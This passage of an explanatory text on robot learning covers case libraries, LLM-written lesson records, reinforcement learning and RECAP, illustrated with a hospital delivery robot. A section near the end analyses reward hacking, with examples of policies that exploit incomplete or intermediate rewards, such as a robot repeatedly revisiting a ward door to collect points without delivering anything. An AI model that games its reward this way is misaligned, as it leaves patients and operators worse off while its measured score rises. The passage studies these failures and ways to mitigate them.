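After about fifty training runs in simulation, the robot's path was 36 per cent shorter than on its first run in a varied world and 23 per cent shorter in a uniform one. In varied worlds, the robot completed about as many missions with the learned libraries as with a carefully hand-built one, but took longer. In uniform worlds, where the hand-built library was less suitable, the robot completed more missions and took less time with the learned libraries. With fixed settings, it completed only 46 per cent of missions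 in the denser uniform world.

Simulation may not reliably show how much such methods help. In *Selection of Behavioral Parameters*, Lee, Likhachev and Arkin (2002) found that adding continuous adjustment to case selection made a significant difference on real robots but not in simulation.

### Forgetting

A case library grows as the robot learns. Herrero, Urdiales and colleagues point out in *A bottom-up robot architecture based on learnt behaviors driven design* that too many cases slow retrieval until the robot reacts too late. The Georgia Tech system avoided this by limiting the size of its library, but once the library was full, the software had to adapt the nearest case to every new situation, however different.

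Kira and Arkin let the software delete a case to make room, and compared several ways of choosing which one. The measures were

- performance, P = (S + 1)/2, where S is the case's success on a scale from −1 to 1
- recency, R = 1/(t + 1), where t is the time since the robot last used the case
- use, U, the case's share of the total time for which the robot has used the cases now in the library.

They tried each alone and in a weighted sum. They also tried random deletion and a more elaborate scheme in which using one case also protects similar ones from deletion. A new case replaces the lowest-scoring case only if that case's score is below a threshold. Otherwise the new case is not added.

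When the library could hold only seven cases, deletion by performance and by the weighted sum worked best. In the densest uniform worlds, both led to shorter trips than keeping every case, but in sparse ones deletion gave slightly worse results. Random deletion worked worst, and with it the robot completed only about half its missions on the harder maps. Deletion by recency also worked poorly. The robot used different cases in different parts of the map, so the software probably kept deleting and recreating the same ones.

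Forgetting cases helped most clearly when the robot's environment changed. Kira and Arkin took case libraries trained in uniform worlds and trained them again in a very different world with dead ends. The system that could not forget did much worse there than if it had started with an empty library. With the better deletion rules, the old library did almost no harm, and some of its cases survived because they were still useful. Forgetting gave no advantage when the library had room for 20 cases, because the library never filled.

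These results apply to a robot that moves from one environment to another. Kira and Arkin say that such a robot need not preserve the full range of problems it can handle. A hospital robot may have to. Its case for clearing the corridor during a fire alarm would score close to zero on use and recency for most of the year, and a rule based on either would delete it to make room for another lunchtime case.

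### Written lessons and frozen networks

Many recent robots store their cases as text notes, which software feeds to a large model whose parameters stay fixed. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "in-context learning" for any method in which demonstrations or experience change a robot's behaviour without changing its network.

*Learning from Physical Experience* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LEXP, a case-based system in which OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra controls a two-armed robot by issuing one command at a time. A separate module reviews what happened and writes lessons. Each lesson has fields for what the robot tried and what followed, when the finding applies, what the evidence does not establish, and which interactions support the finding. A new lesson can replace an old one. Before each move, the module reads the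 lessons alongside the current camera images and sends GPT-6 Astra short advice.

In one task, the robot had to pick up bread with tongs but could not see their tips. On the first attempt, it took 333 seconds to start a movement that gave it a better view. The module recorded when such an inspection helps, and on the next two attempts the robot moved a free wrist camera into position after 88 and 83 seconds.

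Zeng and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, using three tasks with three trials each:

| Version | Successful trials | Completed subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Recent history only | 3 of 9 | 13 of 27 |
| LEXP without stored lessons | 3 of 9 | 12 of 27 |
| LEXP without its planner | 4 of 9 | 16 of 27 |
| Complete LEXP | 7 of 9 | 24 of 27 |

With only nine trials for each version, the gap between seven successes and three could be due to chance. If stored lessons made no difference, a gap at least this wide, in either direction, would still occur about 15 per cent of the time. The three tasks also make the system look better than it did overall. Across all 12 tasks in the study, LEXP succeeded in 23 of 36 trials and the version with only recent history in 19. The whole difference comes from these three tasks, as each version succeeded in 16 of 27 trials on the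 other nine. Some of the lessons also came from earlier in the same attempt, so the comparison does not show how much carries over from one attempt to the next.

The evidence for keeping working program code is stronger. Huang and colleagues report that the RoboRSI system succeeded in 174 of 600 trials with its library of saved routines and 129 of 600 without it. The gain is smaller, but a difference of this size over so many trials is unlikely to be due to chance.

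*RoboDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses more structured records. A language-model agent, the "Doctor", supervises a trained robot policy and can correct its movements or take over the task. After an informative event, the Doctor writes a record that links the reason for acting, the method, the observed effect and the conditions for reuse. The record either joins the library under a new identifier or replaces the one it revises. For example, a record might contain the advice to check that the mouth of a bottle is over the cup before tilting further. The Doctor must then measure the offset again in each scene.

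The software rejects a record with missing fields but does not check whether the diagnosis is correct. A wrong diagnosis in the right format therefore enters the library and can affect every later attempt.

In simulation, RoboDoctor's mean score over 54 tasks rose from 49.7 in its first three attempts at each task to 57.1 in later ones. Scores rose on 24 tasks, stayed the same on 10 and fell on 20, including xylophone playing, where the score dropped from 100 to 50. Yu and colleagues selected the best valid result where several runs were available, and by the later attempts the Doctor had taken over from the policy on some tasks. They acknowledge that the figures do not isolate the benefit of stored experience.

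### How much of the old method remains

Ma and colleagues, who work on software agents, use "case-based learning" only for systems that distil lessons from past cases, and they contrast it with showing a model old cases as examples. That seems too narrow, since the Georgia Tech robots learned from cases without distilling anything into words. A better test is whether the record still contains the situation and the outcome. RoboDoctor's records do, and LEXP's lessons mostly do as well, with references back to the interactions behind them. A lesson reduced to "approach cups from the left" is a rule, even if it began as a case.

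Retrieval has changed more than the records have. In LEXP and RoboDoctor, the model processes the stored records and selects those that apply, rather than calculating a distance. An engineer therefore has no distance weights to inspect and cannot easily predict which record will affect the next movement. The software also cannot average two conflicting lessons the way it can average two gains.

Huang and colleagues describe a retrieval system that scores each record's relevance and selects those above a threshold, up to a maximum number. When no record exceeds the threshold, the robot falls back on its ordinary policy. The Georgia Tech systems, by contrast, always picked a case, however poor the match.

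### Corridors that look alike

A threshold excludes stored cases that are obviously different from the new situation, but not those that match it on every indexed feature and differ in one the index leaves out.

Suppose the delivery robot comes to a corridor with five people per ten metres. This exactly matches the busy-corridor case, so the robot drives with a g2 of 0.67. But the two people in front of it are patients in parked wheelchairs, who cannot step aside as people did for the porter. The robot approaches at 0.2 metres per second. As it draws level with the patients, their pushes turn sideways and increasingly cancel, so it speeds up. A round robot 60 centimetres wide would touch both wheelchairs after another 27 centimetres, at 0.25 metres per second. The porter's gains were right only because people moved, which the case does not record.

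Ram and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem with their two similar dead ends, one of which has a gap at the back. Their system found its way out of both, largely because it indexes cases by the robot's progress as well as its surroundings. If one case fails, the robot tries another. That works when the first failure only makes the path longer, but in the corridor the first failure is a collision.

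One repair is to add a heavily weighted feature for whether people can move aside, but someone has to think of it first. Written records are more promising because a language model can compare a condition such as "the people were able to step back" with a camera image even if no engineer defined that feature. However, the model must first write the condition down, which it is unlikely to do if the robot has only encountered people who can walk.

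Huang and colleagues suggest rechecking records after particular changes. For example, a record of how an object responds to being pushed needs checking after a change of tool or material. A change to the robot's own policy can also make records out of date.

### From cases to a principle

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, derive a general principle from cases and use it to guide the robot. They call this case-supported principle-based behaviour and developed it for robots that care for elderly people.

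In one method, a case compares two actions in the same situation. It records how much better or worse one action fulfils each of several duties, such as preventing harm, doing good and respecting the person's autonomy. Ethicists judge which action is preferable, and software then searches for general conditions on those differences that give the ethicists' answer in every case. An early result was that a carer should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or forgo a great benefit. A robot that reminds people to take their medicine can use a principle like this to decide whether to accept a refusal or persist.

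A principle of this kind covers situations far from any stored case, provided the robot can score the duties. People can read the principle and object to it before the robot acts, and the original cases show why each condition is there. Updating the principle is riskier than adding a case to a library, because a new judgement may force the software to find a different principle, which could change the robot's decisions everywhere. A new corridor case mainly affects what the robot does in similar corridors.

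The wheelchairs would still be a problem, because the principle will permit the same movement if the robot scores the risk of harm in that corridor as it would for people who can step aside. The method also depends on cases where the ethicists agree, so it is least useful where people most dispute what the robot should do.

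## Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the robot learns from scores, so nobody has to show it the right action. The delivery robot could therefore find a way through a crowd that no porter has used, but it will also try some that any porter would avoid.

### Reward, value and advantage

The reward r is the score for a single step. An engineer might give the delivery robot −1 for every second of a trip, 0 on arrival and −300 for a trip that fails. The return is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the trip. If the robot reaches the ward 90 seconds from now, its return is −90. Some methods discount later rewards, multiplying them by γ, a number below 1, once for each step of delay.

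The value V(x) of a situation x is the return the robot can expect on average from there if it keeps to its present policy. The advantage of a stretch of driving is the amount by which it beat that expectation:

A = (reward during the stretch) + V(situation at the end) − V(situation at the start)

Suppose the robot expects to need another 60 seconds, so V is −60. It spends 10 seconds driving into a group of visitors, after which V is −75. The advantage is −10 − 75 + 60, or −25. If it had instead spent those 10 seconds turning into a clear side corridor and reached a point where V was −45, the advantage would have been +5.

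Advantages help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which action caused a much later result. Physical Intelligence's company announcement *π∗0.6* (2025) gives an example from making coffee. A robot that picks up the espresso machine's filter holder at the wrong angle fails only when it tries to insert the holder. An accurate value function V drops at the bad grasp, so the grasp gets the negative advantage.

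A robot also needs to explore by trying actions that do not currently look best, because it cannot learn the return of an action it never takes. Under a common rule, the robot picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one that looks best.

### One near-collision

Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, keeps a table Q(s, a) of the return to expect from taking action a in situation s. After each action, the robot corrects one entry. Martinson and Arkin, in *Learning to Role-Switch in Multi-Robot Systems*, give the rule as

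Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·(r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here s′ is the situation the robot ends up in, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The bracket is the difference between what happened and what the table predicted. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference added to the table's entry.

Suppose the delivery robot can enter a crowded corridor with a bold setting, g1 = 1 and g2 = 0.5, or a cautious one, with g2 raised to 0.75. Between two people standing side by side, the first drives it at 0.4 metres per second and the second at 0.1. Its table has 2 for bold and 1 for cautious, so it goes in boldly. A patient steps out, the robot stops a few centimetres short, and the trip ends with a reward of −6. There is no next situation, so with α = ½ the update is

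Q(crowd, bold) = 2 + ½·(−6 − 2) = −2

The cautious entry is still 1, so the robot will be cautious the next time the corridor is crowded. It learned this only by having the near-collision. A porter could have taught it the same thing with a joystick, without frightening anyone.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the bold entry would have fallen only to 1.2, and the robot would have gone in boldly again. A second near-collision would have lowered the entry to 0.48. A low learning rate prevents the robot from overreacting to a fluke, but here it would have led to another near-collision.

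The near-collision may have been a fluke. Suppose an uneventful bold trip scores 2. Three such trips would raise the bold entry from −2 to 0, then 1, then 1.5, and the robot would prefer the bold setting again. If it chooses its setting at random on one trip in ten, it picks bold on one trip in twenty, so it needs about 60 trips to make three bold ones. Without this exploration, it would stay cautious permanently.

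Exploring through random actions is awkward in a building full of patients. Konidaris and Hayes (2005), in *An Architecture for Behavior-Based Reinforcement Learning*, object that random exploration requires an occasional "completely irrational action". They suggest a separate, low-priority drive to explore, so that the robot experiments only when it has nothing else to do. The delivery robot is probably free at night, when the corridors are empty and it can't learn about crowds. It could instead explore by day, within limits enforced at run time that rule out the worst experiments.

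### Choosing between ready-made behaviours

The table for the corridor has two entries, but a table over raw sensor readings and motor commands is far larger. Konidaris and Hayes point out that a robot with just 16 bits of sensor input has over 65,000 possible readings. With 100 possible velocity commands, the table has more than six million entries, and the robot has to try each one several times. They add that a real robot will probably break down if it runs continuously for more than a few hours.

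Researchers in the 1990s and 2000s got around this by having robots learn which ready-made behaviour to activate. In Balch's *Integrating Learning with Motor Schema-Based Control for a Robot Soccer Team*, simulated footballers chose between going to the ball, getting behind it and dropping back towards their own goal, based only on whether they were behind the ball. With three choices in each of two situations, each robot had nine possible policies. When every player got +1 for a goal scored and −1 for a goal conceded, the learning teams beat a hand-coded team with the same behaviours by an average of 6 points to 4.

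Martinson and Arkin applied reinforcement learning at a higher level, to the choice of a robot's role. Their simulated robots collected mines while an enemy tried to disable them, and each robot chose between the roles of forager, soldier and mechanic. Each role was a complete program, including the order in which to find, pick up and deliver a mine. Four yes-or-no observations and the robot's current role give 48 situations, of which 21 cannot occur. With three roles to choose from in each of the remaining 27, the table needs only 81 entries.

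With one arbitrary set of learning parameters, the learning robots did worse than a team following a simple hand-written rule: forage by default, fight if an enemy is in sight and repair if a teammate is disabled. After Martinson and Arkin tuned the learning and exploration rates separately for each map, the learning team matched or beat the rule. This comparison somewhat favours the learning team, because the rule got no such tuning. Learning also saves little work if someone has to retune it for every map. A pair of policies learned in simulation ran successfully on two real robots, one acting mainly as forager and the other as soldier and mechanic.

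Ready-made behaviours also make exploration safer. All the movements in these roles included obstacle avoidance, so a randomly chosen role was still a reasonable thing for a robot to do, which is rarely true of a randomly chosen motor command. However, the robot can learn only to choose among the behaviours it is given. If bold and cautious are the only settings, the delivery robot cannot learn to wait at the corridor's entrance for a minute until the crowd has gone.

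### RECAP

A vision-language-action model does not choose from a short list of behaviours. RECAP, which Physical Intelligence announced in November 2025, is one way to apply reinforcement learning to such a model. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the conference Robotics: Science and Systems, describes the method in full.

The company first trains the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then fine-tunes it on demonstrations of the target task. After that, each round of RECAP follows the same steps.

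First, the robots attempt the task and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Some attempts also include human-gated corrections.

Next, the software turns these marks into rewards. Each step earns a reward of −1, except the last, which earns 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large penalty if it failed. The return from any moment in a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps left. The software scales returns to between −1 and 0, using the longest attempt at each task, so that short and long tasks are comparable.

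A second, smaller network then learns the value function. Given the camera images and the instruction, it outputs a probability for each of 201 bins covering the range of returns. Training raises the probability of the bin containing the return the robot went on to get. The value is the average over the bins, weighted by probability.

The software uses these values to calculate the advantage of each short run of actions and compares it with a threshold for the task. It gives the actions the text label "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above the threshold and "Advantage: negative" if it is below. Operators' corrections always get the positive label, regardless of their calculated advantage.

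Finally, the policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is in use, the software always supplies the positive label.

This last step follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose 80 per cent of the delivery robot's past drives through crowds were bold and 20 per cent were cautious, and that 10 per cent of the bold drives and 60 per cent of the cautious ones earned the positive label. Then 8 per cent of all drives were bold and positive, and 12 per cent were cautious and positive. After one round of training to imitate these records, a policy given the positive label as input will be cautious in 12 cases out of 20, or 60 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent.

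Labels cannot make the robot wait at the entrance if no recorded drive includes waiting there. Amin and colleagues call their approach to exploration relatively naive because it relies on randomness in the policy and on human interventions to find new behaviour.

After each round, both networks restart from their original pre-trained parameters and train on all the data collected so far for that task, because Amin and colleagues found that this avoids drift. A round takes about 200 hours of computing on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The value function does not run on the deployed robot, so the robot reacts as quickly as before.

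### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a two-armed robot that folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso. They measured the success rate and the throughput, meaning successful completions per hour. On espresso and a varied set of laundry, practice more than doubled the throughput and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations but before any practice. The final success rate was above 90 per cent on everything except the varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours.

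RECAP was also compared with two other ways of improving a policy. Both used the final data that RECAP had collected, which should have helped them slightly. Advantage-weighted regression, which imitates good actions more strongly and largely discards bad ones, had a reasonable success rate on T-shirts and shorts but was much slower. PPO, a standard method that adjusts the policy directly towards higher reward, needed such small updates to stay stable that it did not perform well.

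Two smaller experiments are more relevant to updating a robot in service. In the first, four robots practised on T-shirts without corrections, with 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and throughput rose by half. In the second, Amin and colleagues tightened the definition of success to require that the collar be centred and facing up, and laid out each shirt in a way that often made the earlier policy fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. RECAP can therefore remove one specific fault, provided that someone notices it and marks 1,200 attempts against the stricter definition.

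Improvement was not always steady. On boxes, throughput fell after the first round, then doubled in the second. A factory that had installed the first update would have had a slower robot. The robot was also tested in the same settings where it had practised, so the results don't show how well it would perform in a new workplace.

### After RECAP

In March 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* described a method for improving the hardest few seconds of tasks such as driving small screws, fastening zip ties and plugging in cables. The large model stays fixed and supplies an RL token, a compact summary of what it has computed from the cameras. A small network takes this token and the large model's proposed action, and learns to edit the action. A second small network, the critic, estimates how good the edited action is. Both are small enough to train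 on the robot itself, hundreds of times a second. After 15 minutes of practice spread over two hours, the median attempt at inserting an Ethernet plug took 66 time steps, compared with 228 for the large model alone and 146 for human operators.

In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), AgiBot, whose shared corrections are described in the section on demonstration, applied reinforcement learning to its fleet. Sixteen robots, all using one model, worked for four hours on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. The reward was 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The critic estimates the value of each action, so training can shift each action in the direction that raises its value, whereas RECAP only labels actions as good or bad.

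The final policy averaged 0.95 over the eight tasks, against 0.76 for the model trained only on demonstrations and 0.85 for AgiBot's own version of RECAP. On the four long tasks, where imperfect steps earn half marks, it averaged 0.91 against RECAP's 0.77. Part of the gain comes from predicting a distribution of returns instead of a single average, which can hide a rare success among many failures. When the policy was trained with a single average, its score on the long tasks fell to 0.78.

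*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) does without a value function. It takes the last few seconds before a failure, searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, and trains the policy more heavily on what those robots did next. This is close to case-based retrieval, except that the retrieved examples are used to update the network's parameters. People still mark each attempt and reset the scene, but they provide no new corrections. Mean success over five tasks rose from 81.0 to 97.3 per cent. With 96 robots packing phones into boxes, it rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent.

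With only eight robots, each practising for the same length of time, the method made the policy worse on two of the tasks, probably because a small fleet has too few successes to match its variety of failures. A hospital with three delivery robots should probably not expect the same results as a fleet of 96.

In that study RECAP scored 75.0 per cent on the phones, slightly below the policy it started from, though with 120 trials the difference could easily be due to chance. It is unclear how much these results count against RECAP. *RePO-VLA* (2026) notes that the official code was unavailable when the paper was submitted, so other researchers have had to rebuild the method. The phone experiment also ran RECAP for only one round, and Amin and colleagues' box results show that one round can be misleading.

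### Practising in batches, at every step or in simulation

These methods differ in how often the robot's behaviour changes.

| Method | When the policy changes | Practice in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP | After each batch of attempts | 300 to 960 attempts per round |
| Learning while Deploying | Every 50 training steps, while the robots work | 16 robots for 4 hours |
| RL tokens | Continuously, on the robot itself | As little as 15 minutes |
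| Q-learning over roles | After every choice of role | Repeated simulated missions |

Batch updating responds more slowly than continuous updating. If a new clinic opens on Monday and the next round of training is on Friday, the delivery robot will misjudge the crowd all week. But each round produces a finished candidate policy that engineers can examine while the current one keeps working, perhaps by estimating from existing records how the candidate would have done. With continuous updating, the policy may change within an hour of an engineer testing it.

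Drift is also harder to control in a continuous learner, because each update builds on the last, whereas RECAP can start each round from its original parameters. Wang and colleagues limit drift by keeping the policy close to a fixed copy made before practice began. They acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety during execution.

Practice in simulation avoids the danger to patients and wear on the robot's motors. Balch's simulated robots played a thousand ten-point games in each experiment. *WCM* (2026) gives the risk of damaging a robot arm as one reason to learn from stored data instead of making each update depend on fresh real-world attempts. Engineers no longer have to program every simulated scene, because a policy can practise inside the predictions of a learned world model, a network that predicts what the cameras would show after a given action. Qin, Wu and colleagues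 (2026) survey these models in *Towards Agentic Robots*.

A simulated near-collision harms no one, but what the robot learns from it is only as accurate as the simulation. If simulated patients always step aside, the bold setting will score highly even if real patients do not step aside.

### A reward that leaves something out

Reinforcement learning increases whatever the reward measures. The reward at the start of this section counts seconds and failed trips but has no term for passing too close to patients. Suppose a cautious trip takes 100 seconds and a bold one takes 80 but passes four patients too closely. The robot will learn to make the bold trip, because its reward is −80 and the cautious trip's is −100. If the hospital would accept a delay of 10 seconds to avoid each close pass, the bold trip should score −120, so the robot has learned the worse behaviour even though its measured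 reward has risen.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) defines reward hacking as a case in which a policy trained on a proxy for the true reward does worse on the true reward than the policy it replaced.

In an early experiment with robot footballers, Balch changed only the reward. In the second version, only the robot nearest the ball gained a point when its team scored or lost one when the other side scored. A goalkeeper could therefore lose points but hardly ever gain any. All ten teams learned to play four forwards, and they lost to the hand-coded team by 4 points to 6.

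*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang, 2021) analyses a case in which a person cares about several attributes of the world but a machine's reward covers only some of them. When the attributes compete for limited resources, the machine can increase the ones it is rewarded for by taking resources from the others. The paper gives conditions under which unlimited optimisation of any such incomplete reward makes the person's total utility arbitrarily low. For a robot in a corridor, travel time and people's personal space compete in this way, although the robot's top speed limits how far it can optimise.

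Rewarding intermediate steps is a natural way to speed up learning, but it can cause a different failure. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate step can make it optimal to stay at that step. Suppose the delivery robot gets 1 point for reaching the ward door and 10 for handing over lunch, so a full round earns 11 points, and that the round takes 200 seconds. If the robot can back away from the door and return every 10 seconds, it earns 20 points in the same time without delivering any lunch.

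Engineers cannot expect to find an imperfect proxy for the true reward that is immune to exploitation. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that exploits exist for any nontrivial proxy. An exact equivalent of the true reward is an exception, but an engineer who had one would not need a proxy. The proof shows that a harmful policy exists, but not whether training will find it.

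### Staying close, asking people and learning the reward

One reply is to keep the new policy close to a reference policy that people already trust. A standard version subtracts a penalty β times the difference between the two policies, and the best policy under that penalty is

π(a | x) ∝ π_ref(a | x) · exp(A(x, a)/β)

Suppose the reference policy acts cautiously 90 per cent of the time and boldly the other 10 per cent, and the flawed reward makes the advantage of acting boldly 1 higher than that of acting cautiously. The new policy acts boldly 23 per cent of the time if the penalty weight β is 1, and 86 per cent of the time if β is 0.25. The penalty slows the shift towards the wrong behaviour but does not reverse it, and it slows good changes just as much.

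The way closeness between policies is measured also matters. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares limiting the change in the policy's action probabilities with limiting the change in the situations it reaches. Limiting the change in situations did better on the true reward in several test environments. This may be because a small change in actions can lead to very different situations. For example, turning left instead of right at one corridor junction changes a single action, but it can send the robot through intensive care.

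People can also judge the outcomes, as in RECAP. A person can mark a trip as a failure because a patient looked frightened, even if no engineer included that in the reward. But someone has to see it happen. A nurse who sees only that lunch has arrived will mark the trip as a success, even if the robot drove boldly enough to frighten a patient on the way. People's time also limits how much the robot can practise, though marking a trip as a success or failure takes far less time than giving a correction.

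Learned rewards replace the person with a network that scores the video. *Large Reward Models* (2026) gives examples of real robots that overcame particular faults after training on such scores. However, *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that models of this kind give conflicting rewards to the same recorded motion when only the wording of the instruction changes. Checking a learned reward against old recordings is not enough, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the network overrates. *CriticHack* (2026) therefore evaluates visual rewards while a robot policy is being optimised against them.

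Zhuang's remedy is to let the person revise the reward over time, and the stricter rule about collars is a small example. The delivery robot's reward would also benefit from revision. If an uneventful bold trip scores 2, a near-collision scores −6 and a fraction p of bold trips end in one, then bold trips average 2 − 8p. That is more than the cautious setting's 1 whenever p is below one in eight. By choosing −6, the engineer accepted a near-collision on almost one bold trip in eight, a rate no hospital would have agreed to if it had been stated explicitly. A penalty of −62 would lower the limit to one in 64.

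The values in the robot's table would still reflect the old penalty. If the robot has stored only its scores, it needs new near-collisions to correct them. If it has stored what happened on each trip, an engineer can rescore the old trips.

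## How the three methods compare and combine

Demonstrations, stored cases and rewards can all change how the delivery robot drives, but they differ in what they require from people and in what else they change.

| Question | Demonstration | Cases | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evidence does it use? | Recordings of a person doing or correcting the task | Records of a situation, an action and its result | The robot's own attempts, with scores |
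| Who supplies the standard of good behaviour? | The teacher, by acting | Whoever judges how each case turned out | Whoever writes the reward or marks the attempts |
| How far does one update reach? | Wherever the changed gains or parameters apply | Situations that match the case | Situations that share the changed table entry or parameters |
| How quickly does it take effect? | After retraining, which can take seconds or days | The next time the software retrieves the case | After one action with a table, after a batch with RECAP |
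| Can a person read the change? | Yes for two gains, no for a large network | Usually | Yes for a small table, no for a large network |
| Can engineers undo one item? | By retraining without the recording | By deleting the case | By recalculating a table or retraining a network |

Case-based learning needs the least evidence to start, because a single record can change what the robot does in one kind of place. *Experience Based Adaptation of Locomotion Behaviors for Kinematically Complex Robots* (2015) gives this as the reason for using cases to choose a robot's motion settings, since the robot has few experiences at the start of a mission.

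In all three methods, people decide what counts as good behaviour, but they express it differently. A porter can show the robot where to stop without being able to explain why. An engineer who writes a reward has to express the same preference in numbers, but can then use it to score thousands of attempts that no porter watches.

### A trolley in the corridor

Suppose a linen trolley completely blocks a ground-floor corridor. The delivery robot has its original gains, g1 = 1 and g2 = 0.5, and treats the trolley as an obstacle of radius 0.5 metres. The push from the trolley is at most half as strong as the pull of the goal. Without intervention, the robot drives on until its emergency stop halts it.

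With learning from demonstration, a porter takes the joystick before that happens. The porter drives at 1 metre per second along the clear part of the corridor, stops one metre from the trolley's centre and waits for someone to move it. The clear stretch gives g1 = 1. At one metre the push has strength 0.75, so standing still there means

g1 − 0.75·g2 = 0

which gives g2 = 1.33.

A case-based system can take the same gains from the same recording, but it stores them in a case for "trolley across the corridor, no way round". In other situations the software retrieves other cases, and the robot keeps its gains of 1 and 0.5.

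The reinforcement learner has no porter. Suppose its table distinguishes only "clear ahead" from "something ahead", and that the robot can either carry on or take another route. When something is ahead, the table has 2 for carrying on and 1 for another route. The robot carries on, the emergency stop halts it, and the trip fails with a reward of −4. With a learning rate of ½,

Q(something ahead, carry on) = 2 + ½·(−4 − 2) = −1

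and the robot now prefers another route.

The next morning, the robot is on the third floor. The corridor is empty except for a nurse, 0.8 metres ahead and 0.6 metres to the left.

| Method | What changed on the ground floor | What the robot does near the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| No update | Nothing | Moves forward at 0.7 and right at 0.23 |
| Demonstration | g2 rose from 0.5 to 1.33 | Moves forward at 0.2 and right at 0.6 |
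| Cases | The library gained one record | Moves forward at 0.7 and right at 0.23 |
| Reinforcement learning | One table entry fell from 2 to −1 | Turns back and takes another route |

The robot updated by demonstration now moves three times as fast sideways as forwards, so it will soon reach the wall. The robot updated by reinforcement learning abandons a corridor it could easily have driven through. Only the robot updated with stored cases behaves on the third floor as it did before.

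These differences depend as much on how the software groups situations as on the method. A table with a separate row for trolleys would have left the robot's behaviour on the third floor unchanged, and if the case had been indexed only as "something ahead", the robot would have used the trolley's gains with the nurse. However, a local update may not carry over to similar situations. If someone leaves a laundry cage across the corridor next week, the robot with the demonstrated gains will stop one metre short of it, while the case-based robot may drive up to it as it would have before the update.

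### Undoing the trolley

An engineer who wants to undo the update can delete the case, or refit the two gains without the porter's recording. In the Q-table, however, the trolley's effect soon mixes with later experience. Suppose the robot twice experiments with carrying on past an obstacle and scores 2 each time. The entry rises from −1 to 0.5 and then to 1.25. Without the trolley it would still be 2, so 0.75 of the original drop of 3 remains.

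With a complete log, the engineer can calculate that 0.75 and add it back. But the robot has also been avoiding obstacles, and the log does not contain the trips it would otherwise have made.

In a large network, a single recording can affect many parameters, and the reliable way to remove its effect is to train again without it. RECAP already trains afresh in every round, so engineers can leave the recording out of the next round. If a system trains its network continuously, engineers have to go back to a copy saved before the network was trained on the recording and repeat the later training without it.

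### Cases that reinforcement learning refines

Case libraries can also be hard to read and undo. In *Multistrategy Learning in Reactive Control Systems for Autonomous Robotic Navigation*, Ram and Santamaria (1993) combined cases with reinforcement learning in a simulated robot. The robot started with cases that contained very little useful information and improved them as it drove.

Ram and Santamaria's *Continuous Case-Based Reasoning* describes how to adjust a robot's gains using stored cases. Each case pairs a stretch of sensor history, such as the changing density of obstacles, with the history of the gains over the same period. The software compares the robot's recent readings with every part of each case and finds the match with the smallest mean squared difference. It then adjusts the robot's gains using the values in the best-matching case.

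After each use, if the case fits the present situation better than it fitted earlier ones, the software moves it towards the present situation. If the fit is a little worse, the software leaves the case as it is. If the fit is very bad, the software creates a new case.

The formula for moving a case comes from reinforcement learning, but its reward is the relative quality of the match, not whether the robot reached its goal. This reward favours cases that capture common surroundings, and by itself it cannot distinguish good driving from bad. Ram and Santamaria nevertheless report good results in extensive simulations, on measures that included the number of navigation problems solved and the quality of the paths.

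Each resulting case blends several trips into what Ram and Santamaria call a "virtual" case, an experience the robot could have had but perhaps never did. They acknowledge that these cases "are not easy to interpret". Deleting one also removes what it absorbed from all the trips blended into it. The advantages of cases in the comparison above therefore apply only to libraries that keep separate, readable records.

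Reinforcement learning can also benefit from stored cases. In *Recognizing the Enemy*, Auslander, Lee-Urban and colleagues built a program for a team-based shooting game in which each case contains a complete Q-table. When conditions change, the program can retrieve an old table that suits them instead of relearning the entries. A hospital robot could likewise keep one table for visiting hours and another for the night.

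### Cases with learning momentum

Learning momentum adjusts a robot's gains in small steps as it drives. If the robot is making good progress, the software keeps moving the gains a little further in the same direction; if not, it tries slightly different values. After some time on open ground, for example, the robot speeds up and gives less weight to obstacles.

Researchers at Georgia Tech have classified learning momentum in different ways. The project page *Mobile Autonomous Robot Software* lists it as a specialised form of reinforcement learning, while Lee and Arkin's *Adaptive Multi-Robot Behavior via Learning Momentum* calls it a variation on methods for adjusting parameters.

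Lee and colleagues compared three versions of a navigation system, which used cases alone, learning momentum alone, and the two together. In the combined version, a retrieved case changes the gains suddenly, and learning momentum then searches for better values from that starting point. Cases can shorten missions, but the result depends on having a suitable library, which is sometimes difficult to choose for a real robot. Learning momentum needs no library and gives a high success rate, but it does not shorten missions.

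In simulation, the combined system did as well as cases alone and better than learning momentum alone. On real robots, it did significantly better than either. One likely explanation is that the case library's gains suited the simulated robot well enough to leave little room for improvement, but were slightly wrong for the real robots, where learning momentum corrected them. If so, an engineer who tested only in simulation would have removed learning momentum because it appeared to add nothing.

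The experiment provides less evidence about lasting updates. The system was given its set of cases, and learning momentum searches for better gains during the run without relying on earlier experience. For the effects of learning momentum to last, the software would have to write the improved gains back into the case library.

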